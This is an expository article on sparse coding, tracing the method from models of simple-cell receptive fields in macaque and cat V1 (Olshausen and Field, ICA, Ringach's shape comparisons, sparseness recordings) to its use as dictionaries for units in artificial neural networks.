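# Sparse coding from models of visual cortex to neural network dictionaries

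## What a sparse code is

Sparse coding describes each item of data, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a sum of a few elements from a large set. It learns that set from examples. The method has roots in neuroscience and signal processing. Its best-known result is from 1996, when Olshausen and Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* and obtained patterns much like those that certain cells in the mammalian brain respond to. Since 2021 researchers have applied the same idea to the internal states of artificial neural networks, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild their input from a few active units.

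### Simple cells

These cells are in primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s, found that many cells there respond to bars and edges at a particular angle, and they classified the cells as simple or complex. By their criteria, which studies of orientation selectivity still cite, a simple cell has separate regions where light excites it and where light inhibits it.

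It adds up the light falling on those regions roughly linearly, and under diffuse light the effects of the two kinds of region cancel out. Hubel and Wiesel called every other cell complex. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, which lists these criteria, adds that a complex cell is much less sensitive to the stimulus's position in the visual field.

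The receptive field of a visual neuron is the pattern of light to which it responds. Experimenters find this pattern by probing the neuron with stimuli. For a simple cell, the receptive field can be written as a map with positive numbers where light raises the cell's firing rate and negative numbers where light lowers it. Multiplying the map by the image's brightness at each point and summing the products approximates the cell's response fairly well.

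Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, made such maps for V1 cells in anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys' eyes faced a rapid sequence of striped gratings that varied in slant, stripe width and position. Correlating a cell's impulses with the gratings gave the weight of each grating in the cell's receptive field, and adding up the weighted gratings produced the map. Small eye movements can ruin a measurement of this kind, so Ringach threw out 37 of 107 recordings and kept 70. A Gabor function, the standard description of these fields, fitted the maps reasonably well:

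h(x′, y′) = A · exp(−x′²/2σₓ² − y′²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential makes them fade out from the centre. The coordinates x′ and y′ give the position relative to the centre of the field, on axes rotated so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ along them. A is the strength of the pattern, σₓ and σᵧ are the widths of the fading envelope in the two directions, and f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle. The phase φ sets the position of the stripes within the envelope. At φ = 0 the pattern is symmetric, with a bright bar in the middle and darker flanks. At φ = 90 degrees one side is bright and the other dark, as at an edge. With the two coordinates of the centre and the angle of the stripes, eight numbers describe a cell.

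The fit has limits as a description of V1, since some of Ringach's cells had round, blob-like fields with little preference for any slant. But Olshausen and Field, like others in the literature, describe the typical simple cell's field as localized (it covers a small part of the scene), oriented, and bandpass (the cell responds only to stripes within a limited range of widths).

### Efficient coding

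One explanation of why cells in V1 have fields of this shape goes back to the physiologist Horace Barlow, who proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961) that the relays along a sensory pathway recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing comparatively little information. Redundancy here means the fraction of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. Barlow's example is the morning paper, which leaves out that the sun set last night because readers can take that for granted.

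To make the idea precise, Barlow assumed that a relay could vary only the average rate of impulses in its output. Reducing redundancy then means using few impulses for common inputs and many only for rare ones. Barlow also pointed out that the sensory areas of cortex contain vastly more cells than incoming fibres, and that a larger population can carry the same information with fewer impulses in total. As an extreme case, Barlow speculated, for entertainment, that a million cells producing ten impulses a second between them might represent everything a person perceives, with each cell firing about once a day.

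By 1972 the emphasis had moved from impulses to active neurons. Barlow argued in *Single Units and Sensation* that the sensory system is organized to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. The general view that sensory systems represent their natural inputs economically is called efficient coding. On its own, it does not predict that neurons respond to bars and edges. That prediction also requires some fact about the images animals see, and Olshausen and Field conjectured that any given natural image can be represented with a small number of descriptors out of a large set.

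### Dictionary, atoms and coefficients

The conjecture has a simple mathematical form:

x = Da + noise

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a patch. D is the dictionary, a table whose columns are the vectors that the method combines to build inputs. Each column is called an atom, or a basis function when the inputs are images. The list a is the input's code. It holds one coefficient per atom, which gives the amount of that atom in the input. The noise term is the part of the input that the weighted sum of atoms leaves out. The dictionary D is the same for every input, while a varies.

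A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the input has dimensions. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, give a typical setting of 10 by 10 pixel patches, which have 100 dimensions, with 256 atoms and more than 100,000 training patches. Overcompleteness makes room for specialised atoms, but if the atoms can reproduce every input, each input has infinitely many exact codes, and choosing among them requires a criterion other than accuracy.

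Sparse coding decides by adding a cost. Given D, it looks for the code that minimises

½‖x − Da‖² + λ · cost(a)

where the first term is half the squared error of the reconstruction and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Learning the dictionary means minimising the same total over many inputs while adjusting D as well.

Two sparsity penalties are in common use. The first counts the nonzero coefficients. It measures sparsity directly, but finding the best code under it is intractable in general because the search runs over subsets of atoms. The second adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. This sum is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard algorithms can reliably minimise the total objective when the dictionary is fixed.

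Mairal and colleagues explain in terms of forces why a sum-of-sizes cost produces exact zeros. This cost pulls each coefficient towards zero with constant strength, however small the coefficient already is, so a weak coefficient reaches exactly zero. A cost on the squares pulls less as the coefficient shrinks, so it makes coefficients small without making them zero. Mairal and colleagues also caution that there is no strict relation between the two sparsity costs for general dictionaries. Raising λ usually gives a code with more zeros, but in a few cases it gives one with fewer.

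The atoms also need a limit on their length. Doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the sum of coefficient sizes. Without a limit, the atoms would grow indefinitely, and the penalty on that sum would shrink toward zero without making the code sparser.

### Three atoms in a plane

A dictionary small enough to check by hand shows all of this. Take inputs with two dimensions and three atoms of length 1, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

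- d1 = (1, 0)
- d2 = (0.5, 0.87)
- d3 = (−0.5, 0.87)

Three atoms in two dimensions make the dictionary overcomplete. Because d1 + d3 = d2, every code of the form (t, 1 − t, t) exactly reconstructs an input equal to d2, for any number t. Setting t = 0 gives d2 alone, and t = 1 gives d1 + d3. Least squares, the textbook choice when a problem has many exact solutions, selects the code with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is at t = 1/3.

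| Code (a1, a2, a3) | Active coefficients | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| d2 alone: (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d1 + d3: (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Least squares: (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

All three codes have zero error, so only the cost separates them. Both sparsity costs are lowest for d2 alone, and every other value of t gives a higher result on both. The code d1 + d3 has a lower count than the least-squares code but a higher sum of sizes, a small example of the loose relation that Mairal and colleagues warn about. The sum of squares is lowest for the code that uses every atom, which is why least squares does not yield sparse codes.

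### Four things called sparse

The word "sparse" has at least four meanings in this literature, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

In sparse coding proper, a code is sparse when few of its coefficients are active for each input. In *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020) trained a dictionary of 128 atoms on 1,000 images of line graphs and bar charts. The code for one image patch used only 5 of the 128 coefficients, whereas all 128 filters in a conventional network with a matching architecture responded to the same patch.

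Statisticians more often use "sparse" to mean having few nonzero weights. A regression model that predicts an outcome from a hundred variables is sparse if most of its weights are zero, and those weights stay fixed for every case. A code can be sparse whether or not the weights are. In the example above, the code (0, 1, 0) is sparse, but the atom it uses, d2, has no zero entries.

Barlow's economy of impulses means low average firing. A population can achieve this with very few cells active at any moment or with every cell firing weakly all the time, but only the first would count as a sparse code in the sense of Kim's five coefficients.

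In the remaining sense, sparsity describes the distribution of one cell's or one coefficient's responses over many inputs. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, describe a sparse distribution as having a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. The response is nearly always close to zero but occasionally very large, more often than in a normal distribution with the same variance. They also relate this shape to the penalties above, since penalising the sum of the coefficients' sizes is equivalent to assuming that each coefficient has an exponential distribution, which is similarly shaped.

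Heavy tails and few active coefficients usually go together, but one can occur without the other. If every cell in a population stayed quiet for most images and all of them fired strongly for the same few, each cell would have a heavy-tailed distribution, but the whole population would be active for those few images. If instead the same five cells responded to every image, few cells would be active each time, but none of the five need have heavy tails. Kim and colleagues found that about 4 per cent of the coefficients in their dictionary were active for a typical image, and that most atoms were used less than 5 per cent of the time.

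### Units in an artificial network

An artificial neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the unit's activation. For one input, the activations of all the units at one place in the network form a vector. From here on, "activation" on its own means that vector.

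Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The three atoms show how such a unit can arise. Suppose a network has two units and has to register whether a text is in French, mentions a date or contains computer code. Let the activation be d1 for French, d2 for a date and d3 for code. The second unit then outputs 0.87 for both dates and code, so its output alone is not enough to tell them apart. Sparse coding with the three atoms as its dictionary can tell them apart. Given the activation d2, it returns (0, 1, 0), which represents a date.

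Sparse coding can also give the wrong answer. A French text that contains code but no date produces d1 + d3, which is the same activation, so sparse coding again returns a date. Its answer is right only if the properties occur a few at a time and the dictionary contains the right atoms. In V1, researchers could compare a learned dictionary with receptive fields that had already been measured. Nobody has comparable measurements for the inside of a language model, so it is unclear whether the success of sparse coding in visual cortex gives any reason to treat sparse features as the natural units for analysing artificial networks.

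## How a code learned from photographs came to resemble V1 cells

In the mid-1990s, several groups trained learning algorithms on natural images, hoping they would develop receptive fields like those of simple cells. According to Olshausen and Field, none had produced a set of patterns that were localized, oriented and bandpass and could together represent any image patch.

### Why principal components fail

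Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, requiring that the directions be at right angles and the coefficients along them be uncorrelated. Olshausen and Field ran it on 8-by-8-pixel patches of natural scenes. The 64 resulting patterns spread over the whole patch, and the vast majority looked like no known receptive field in cortex. PCA gives identical-looking patterns for artificial images that match natural images in strength at every spatial frequency but have random phases. Such images contain no edges, so the patterns cannot depend on edges.

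Any image is a sum of striped waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its stripes). An edge occurs where waves of many frequencies line up, which depends on their phases. PCA cannot detect this alignment because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which depend on the amplitudes alone. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, point out that an image without its phase information looks like noise, while an image with flattened amplitudes is still recognisable.

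Pairwise correlations between pixels also don't determine a unique set of filters. If the outputs of a set of filters are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rotating them produces another set with the same property, so there are infinitely many such sets. One is the principal components, suitably scaled. Another consists of tiny spots with an opposing surround, roughly like the receptive fields of cells in the retina. Selecting edge-like filters from these sets requires a criterion that goes beyond pairwise correlations.

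### The cost function and its prior

Olshausen and Field's criterion was sparsity. Apart from a constant factor, their cost for one patch is

E = ½‖x − Da‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

This is the general sparse coding cost, with the sparsity term written as a function S of each coefficient and σ as a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S and got qualitatively similar results. Among codes with the same sum of squares, all three functions give a smaller total when the activity is concentrated in few coefficients. With the logarithm, the sparsity term is log 10, or about 2.3, for the code (3, 0) and 2 log 5.5, or about 3.4, for (2.12, 2.12), which has the same sum of squares.

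The penalty is also an assumption about how images come about. Suppose that every patch arises as x = Da + noise, with Gaussian noise of variance s² on each pixel. Suppose also that each coefficient takes its value independently of the others, with probability proportional to exp(−βS(aᵢ/σ)), where β is a constant. This second assumption is the prior, meaning what the model expects of the coefficients before any patch arrives. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a code given the patch is then proportional to

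exp(−‖x − Da‖²/2s²) · Πᵢ exp(−βS(aᵢ/σ))

Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, and multiplying the sum by s² gives E, with λ = βs². The code that minimizes E is therefore the most probable one, and the sparsity penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior, up to a scale factor. Noisier images need a larger λ. Olshausen gave a similar probabilistic interpretation the same year in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (1996) and used it to make the link to statistical independence explicit.

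Choosing S therefore means choosing a prior. The function |x| gives a Laplacian distribution, two exponentials back to back, and log(1 + x²) with β = 1 gives a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails. The function −exp(−x²) corresponds to no proper distribution, because exp(−βS) approaches a nonzero constant for large |x| instead of falling to zero. A penalty on the squares gives a Gaussian prior. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, explain that this choice fails because, with Gaussian noise, it makes the whole model Gaussian, so the model can describe only pairwise structure, as PCA does.

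### Settling the code and learning the dictionary

Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the dictionary stays fixed while the coefficients for one patch settle according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ measures the match between the patch and atom i, and is the sum over pixels of the patch times the atom. Cᵢⱼ is the same sum for atoms i and j, so it measures their overlap. S′ is the slope of S. The match drives a coefficient up, the overlap term subtracts what the active atoms already account for, and the slope term pulls the coefficient towards zero.

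The three atoms in the plane, d1, d2 and d3, illustrate the equation. Let the input be d2, with S = |x|, σ = 1 and λ = 0.1. The matches are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so on the match alone all three atoms would be active. But once a2 has risen to 0.9, the overlap of 0.5 between d1 and d2 reduces the drive to a1 by 0.45. The remaining 0.05 is weaker than the penalty's pull of 0.1 towards zero, so a1 stays at zero, and a3 does too for the same reason. The code settles at (0, 0.9, 0). Explaining away is the name for this effect, in which one atom's coefficient falls because another atom already accounts for the same part of the input. The penalty also shrinks the surviving coefficient from 1 to 0.9.

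In the second step, the dictionary changes after a batch of patches:

Δdᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ(x − Da)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average over the batch, and η is a small constant that sets the learning rate. Each atom moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its own coefficient. Over many batches, this yields atoms that let the penalty push coefficients towards zero with the least loss of accuracy. To keep the atoms from growing without limit, Olshausen and Field also adjusted their lengths so that every coefficient kept the same variance. Lewicki and Olshausen later found that this adjustment was needed because the algorithm uses only the most probable code for each patch and ignores how probable the neighbouring codes are. They could drop the adjustment by using an approximation that takes them into account.

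The photographs also needed preparation. In natural scenes the low spatial frequencies are much stronger than the high ones, so a squared error mostly rewards getting the broad areas of light and dark right. Olshausen and Field therefore multiplied the amplitude at each spatial frequency f by

R(f) = f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture

The factor f evens out the amplitudes, a step known as whitening. The exponential suppresses the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid produces artefacts.

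### Tests with known components

Before relying on photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the learning rule on artificial images whose components they had chosen. In one set, each pixel took an independent value from a distribution sharply peaked at zero. In another, striped gratings replaced the pixels. The images in the last set were sums of overlapping, non-perpendicular Gabor functions, which PCA cannot recover because its directions must be perpendicular. Starting from random patterns, the algorithm found the true components in every set.

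In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski tested their algorithm on an overcomplete problem in two dimensions. They generated points in a plane from three or four directions, with coefficients drawn from an exponential distribution. The algorithm found the right directions every time, typically in fewer than 20 iterations, but estimated their lengths less precisely. It revised the 1996 method, which they said tended to break down when noise was low or the dictionary was highly overcomplete.

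In all these tests, the data had exactly the structure that the model assumes. Recovering the true components shows that the algorithm works when this assumption holds, but not whether it holds for photographs, which have no known true components to check against. The conditions that guarantee a learned dictionary is the true one are a separate mathematical question. For natural images, Olshausen and Field evaluated the learned components by comparing them with V1 cells.

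### Ten photographs

The training set was ten 512 by 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The dictionary had 192 basis functions for patches of 16 by 16 pixels and started from random values. S was log(1 + x²), and the ratio λ/σ was 0.14. The basis functions changed after every 100 patches and became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

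Nearly all the resulting basis functions were small areas of stripes with a definite orientation, except those with the lowest frequencies, which filled more of the image patch. Together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the highest frequency in a typical basis function's range was about 2.1 times the lowest, compared with 2.8 times for a typical cell. The basis functions were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the receptive fields of simple cells are about twice as long as they are wide. Olshausen and Field considered the figures reasonably similar.

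Training also made the code sparser. The entropy of the coefficients, the average number of bits needed to record one at a fixed precision, fell from 4.6 to 4.0. Their kurtosis, which measures how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is and equals zero for a normal distribution, rose from 7 to 20. The mean squared error was 10 per cent of the image variance. The starting figures come from random basis functions under the same penalty, so the penalty produces a kurtosis of 7 without any learning, and only the rise to 20 reflects a better dictionary.

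This dictionary has 192 basis functions for 256 pixels, so it is not overcomplete by pixel count. In the 1996 letter, however, Olshausen and Field compare the number of basis functions with the "meaningful dimensions" of the input, and in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) they call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the input space has effective dimensions. Their filter had suppressed some of the 256 dimensions. Spatial frequencies below its cut-off of 200 cycles per picture make up about 48 per cent of those that a grid of 512 by 512 pixels can carry. The same share of 256 dimensions is about 120, which would make 192 functions about 1.6 times overcomplete. This is a rough estimate because the filter cuts off gradually.

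In an overcomplete code, the atoms depend on one another, and sparsifying the code uses only those that a given image needs. A unit's response is therefore no longer a purely linear function of the image. In the 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field offered this as a possible explanation for the weak nonlinearities that physiologists observe in simple cells.

### Basis functions and receptive fields

A unit's basis function is what it contributes to the reconstruction, and its receptive field is what it responds to. The two differ whenever atoms overlap. If d1 and d2 are the only atoms in the plane, every input has only one code that reconstructs it exactly. Multiplying the input by (1, −0.58) coordinate by coordinate and summing gives the coefficient of d1, although d1 itself is (1, 0). The −0.58 cancels the part of the input that comes from d2.

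Olshausen and Field therefore tested their units roughly as a physiologist would. They presented single bright pixels, filtered like the photographs, at every position and recorded each coefficient. The resulting maps closely resembled the basis functions. The sparsity penalty made the units somewhat more selective than the basis functions suggest.

Ringach later derived a way to approximate the receptive fields without simulated probing. For small disturbances around a blank image, the network behaves almost linearly, and its receptive fields are approximately the rows of (DᵀD + μI)⁻¹Dᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and μ is a small positive number that depends on the penalty. With μ = 0.1, these rows had a correlation of 0.89 with maps from simulated probing.

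### The same filters from independence

Bell and Sejnowski arrived at similar patterns without an explicit sparsity penalty. Their method, independent component analysis (ICA), assumes that each patch x is a noiseless mixture of as many components as there are pixels. The dictionary is then a square matrix, and its inverse W gives the coefficients directly as u = Wx. ICA seeks a W whose outputs are statistically independent, so that knowing one output reveals nothing about the others. This is a much stronger requirement than zero correlation.

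The algorithm passes each output u through an S-shaped curve, y = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), and adjusts W to maximise the joint entropy of the y values. Joint entropy is high when these values spread evenly over their range and do not duplicate one another. When W stops changing, the average of (2yᵢ − 1)uⱼ is zero for every pair of different outputs. Since 2y − 1 is a nonlinear function of u, this condition involves higher powers of the outputs as well as their correlations, which makes the method sensitive to edges.

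Bell and Sejnowski trained an independent component analysis (ICA) network on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four scenes of trees, leaves and the like. Most of the 144 filters were localized and oriented. The average kurtosis of their outputs was 10.0, compared with 3.7 for principal components and 4.5 for centre-surround filters. The method still favours sparse outputs, because the network's S-shaped output function suits components whose distributions have sharp peaks and heavy tails. When a dictionary has as many atoms as the input has dimensions and there is no noise, sparse coding with a prior of that shape is nearly equivalent to ICA. Sparse coding also allows more atoms than input dimensions, and it can leave directions with little variance out of the code.

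Bell and Sejnowski also found that the basis functions depend on how the images are prepared. On their own images, the basis functions looked like edges running across the patch and were not localized, though the learned filters were. When they ran the algorithm on images preprocessed with Olshausen's filter, the basis functions became localized Gabor-like patches at several scales. Part of the resemblance to V1 in the 1996 result therefore depends on this preprocessing.

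### Comparing whole populations

Averages such as 1.1 octaves reveal little about whether a model produces the right variety of cells. In 1998 van Hateren and van der Schaaf compared distributions instead, in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They photographed 4,212 scenes in woods, open landscapes and towns with a calibrated camera. Each run of ICA used 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels, usually reduced from 324 to 240 dimensions beforehand. They repeated the analysis on dozens of subsets of the images and compared histograms of the filters' properties with published measurements from macaque V1.

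Chi-squared tests showed no significant difference between the model's filters and the cells in spatial-frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length, or the ratio of length to width. Two features of the comparison made agreement easier. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf rescaled the filter lengths to fit the cells, because the model has no natural unit of visual angle, so the test compared only the shapes of the length distributions. They also used the spread between image subsets as the model's margin of error, and that spread was wide. For example, waterside scenes with grass and reeds gave visibly different filters from scenes inside a wood.

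The fifth property, preferred stripe width, did not match. Simple cells prefer a broad range of widths, whereas the ICA filters clustered near the finest scale that the pixel grid allows. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought that using moving images would most likely fix this, because a preliminary analysis of video had produced many filters for coarse patterns, which were associated with faster motion.

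### The objection from shape

Ringach used the maps of his 70 macaque cells to compare the two-dimensional shapes of their receptive fields. From each fitted Gabor function he computed nₓ = σₓf and nᵧ = σᵧf, the width and length of the envelope measured in stripe cycles. These numbers depend on a field's proportions but not on its position, slant or overall size. Both are close to zero for a round blob, and nₓ is large for a field with many stripes.

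The cells lay roughly along a curve from blobs near zero to fields with several elongated bands. The ICA filters formed one tight cluster and had more bands than the cells. The sparse coding fields, which came from a later version of Olshausen's network, were more scattered, but the vast majority also had too many bands. Neither method produced a significant number of blobs, which are common in macaque V1. The sparse coding fields did match those of Ringach's sharply tuned cells in one respect, as both tended to be bright on one side and dark on the other.

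The excess of bands was already visible in the 1996 averages. For a Gabor function, a narrower bandwidth means more stripes under the envelope. If bandwidth is the width at half height, the learned functions' 1.1 octaves corresponds to an nₓ of about 0.5, and the cells' 1.5 octaves to about 0.4. Bandwidth in octaves is undefined for a true blob, because its response never falls to half height on the low-frequency side. Comparing bandwidths can therefore miss the shapes that the models fail to produce.

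Ringach did not conclude that the theories were wrong, because their predictions depend on the filtering of the images, the choice of scenes, the optimisation method and whether the input moves, and nobody had explored these factors thoroughly. He also suggested that the function of simple cells might not be to represent the image fully, or that squared error might be the wrong measure of accuracy. He published the measurements as a benchmark for later models.

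Rehn and Sommer replied in 2007 by changing the kind of sparsity. Their network, sparse-set coding, limits the number of active units, or nonzero coefficients, whereas the 1996 algorithm limits average activity, measured by adding up the sizes of the coefficients. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) reports that Rehn and Sommer's network learned the full set of shapes, including small unoriented spots and long edge detectors, in quantitative agreement with V1.

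The number of units also matters. Zylberberg and colleagues report that a penalty on the sum of sizes can yield the same qualitative variety with four times as many units as pixels, but they did not compare the results quantitatively with cells. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) found that new types of basis function, other than the Gabor shape, appear as the ratio of units to pixels approaches ten. V1 has many more cells than incoming fibres, so the nearly complete dictionaries of the 1990s may have been the wrong models to compare with it.

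Zylberberg and colleagues also addressed a separate weakness of the 1996 learning rule, which is that it is unclear how cortex could carry it out. Changing one connection requires the residual x − Da, which depends on the activity and weights of every other unit. They think a single synapse is unlikely to have access to this information. Their network has units that charge up and emit spikes, and each of its three learning rules uses only information available at the connection or unit it changes. Connections from the image change with the activity at their two ends. Inhibition between two units strengthens when they fire together too often, and each unit's threshold adjusts to keep its average firing rate near a low target. When activity is very sparse and uncorrelated, the rule for connections from the image approximates the 1996 rule on average.

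The network had 1,536 units for patches of 256 pixels, making it six times overcomplete, and used about 75 spikes per patch. Zylberberg and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to its receptive fields and to macaque fields supplied by Ringach, then plotted both by nₓ and nᵧ. The model's points spanned the region that the cells occupied. Spanning the same region is a weaker result than matching how often each shape occurs, and the plot includes only the 116 of 250 macaque fields for which the fitting routine converged. Still, the result shows that sparse coding can produce blobs and fields with few bands.

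### How much the match proves

Methods other than sparse coding also produce Gabor-like filters, which weakens the 1996 result as evidence for a sparse code in V1. ICA is one such method, although it is closely related to sparse coding because it implicitly favors heavy-tailed distributions. Rao and Ballard's *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code* (1998) obtained localized, oriented fields by learning a code that does not change when the image shifts. Bell and Sejnowski mention that Law and Cooper, and separately Shouval, obtained oriented and somewhat localized fields with the BCM rule, a model of how synapses change with activity. More generally, a broad class of rules that strengthen a connection according to a nonlinear function of the unit's output will develop oriented fields on natural images.

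If sparse coding, independence and a range of plasticity rules all predict localized striped fields, finding such fields in V1 does little to favor one over the others. The finding does count against theories that rely on pairwise correlations alone, unless they add special constraints. It also supports the wider idea that simple cells reflect the higher-order statistics of natural scenes. Olshausen and Field went about this far when they wrote that their two objectives, preserving information and sparseness, are sufficient to account for the principal spatial properties of simple cells, a claim that leaves room for other explanations.

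Finer details distinguish the models better. The blobs and the number of bands are evidence against the early versions of both ICA and sparse coding, and they favour models with a limit on active units or a much larger dictionary. But researchers building the later models could aim to match these measurements, and they could choose the number of units, the target activity and the filtering of the images, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

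The models also don't explain much of what simple cells do. Olshausen and Field listed selectivity for the direction of motion as unexplained, along with the highly nonlinear responses of later visual areas. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf added that a linear model leaves out how cells adapt to contrast. Sparseness is a property of a population's activity from one image to the next, so two populations with identical receptive fields could differ greatly in how many cells fire at once. Only recordings of V1 responding to natural scenes can show whether its activity is sparse.

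## Whether V1 itself uses a sparse code

People often make two claims about V1 together. The first is that only a few of its cells respond strongly to any one natural scene. The second is that V1 produces those responses the way the 1996 model does, by trading some reconstruction accuracy for fewer active units.

V1 responses could be sparse even if V1 does not compute a sparse code. Suppose V1 were a bank of Gabor filters with high thresholds and no connections between them. Few filters would respond to a given image, because few would match it well enough, but without connections there could be no explaining away. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) caution that sparse activity in a brain area does not imply that the area implements a sparse coding scheme. Evidence that V1 computes a sparse code has to come from how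 its cells affect one another.

### Lifetime and population sparseness

A cell has high lifetime sparseness if it responds strongly to only a few stimuli. A population has high population sparseness if only a few of its cells respond strongly to a given stimulus. Physiologists commonly use one formula for both:

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

For lifetime sparseness, rᵢ is one cell's response to stimulus i, and n is the number of stimuli. For population sparseness, rᵢ is cell i's response to one stimulus, and n is the number of cells. The formula divides the square of the mean response by the mean of the squared responses. These two quantities are equal when all responses are the same, which gives S = 0. S is 1 when only one response differs from zero, and 0.5 when the responses have an exponential distribution.

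The table shows invented spike counts for four cells and four images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Lifetime sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Cell B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Population sparseness | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | |

For each image, the mean count is 3 and the mean of the squared counts is 21, so population sparseness is (1 − 3²/21)/0.75, or 0.76. By this measure the population is fairly sparse for every image, yet no cell distinguishes one image from another. If every cell instead fired 9 spikes for image 1 and 1 spike for each of the others, lifetime sparseness would be 0.76 and population sparseness 0. If a different cell fired the 9 spikes for each image, both would be 0.76. Sparse coding in the sense of the 1996 model requires different images to activate different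 cells.

Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, note that the averages of the two measures are identical if the cells respond independently of one another, which real cells do not. They also note that multiplying every response by the same factor leaves S unchanged, but adding the same amount to each response changes it. Adding 3 spikes to every count in the table lowers population sparseness from 0.76 to 0.33. Differences in S between two recordings can therefore partly reflect differences in background firing.

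### Recordings during natural scenes

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 neurons in V1 of two awake macaques. To imitate what reaches a cell as an animal looks around a photograph, they cut patches from the photograph along a simulated path of eye movements and played them as a movie while the monkey held its gaze still. The smallest patches covered only the cell's classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus can make the cell fire. The largest were four times as wide.

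Mean lifetime sparseness was 41 per cent for the smallest patches and rose to 52, 61 and 62 per cent for patches two, three and four times as wide. Some of this sparseness came from the burst of spikes that often follows each simulated eye movement. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses within each fixation, the values for the smallest and largest patches fell to 23 and 45 per cent, but sparseness still increased with patch size. In 22 neurons, sequences of gratings gave about the same sparseness as natural movies, so the effect does not seem to need natural scenes.

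To estimate population sparseness, Vinje and Gallant pooled the responses of all cells to all stimuli and measured the kurtosis of the histogram. The kurtosis rose from 4.1 to 10.2 as the patches got larger. But pooling discards which cells responded to which image. All three arrangements of the invented spike counts pool to the same four 9s and twelve 1s, though population sparseness is zero in one of them. Measuring population sparseness properly requires recording many cells' responses to the same images.

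In calcium imaging, experimenters give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires, then film hundreds of cells at once through a microscope. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*. They recorded 1,225 cells in one awake macaque and 982 in another while showing the animals 2,250 natural images. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that cell's peak response across all the images. On average, an image drew strong responses from 6.0 cells (0.49 per cent) in the first monkey and 4.1 (0.42 per cent) in the second.

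Tang and colleagues also found that the average cell responded strongly to 0.49 per cent of the images in one monkey and 0.41 per cent in the other. In each monkey, this figure must equal the average percentage of cells that responded strongly to an image, because both are the number of strong responses divided by the number of cell-image pairs. The match is therefore not evidence about how V1 works, although Tang and colleagues took it as a sign that population and lifetime sparseness go together.

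The 0.5 per cent figure is also closer to the earlier recordings than it looks. A cell whose responses to 2,250 images followed an exponential distribution would have S = 0.5, about the middle of Vinje and Gallant's range, and would exceed half its peak response for only about 2 per cent of the images. This percentage tends to shrink as the set of images grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an image that evokes a higher peak response.

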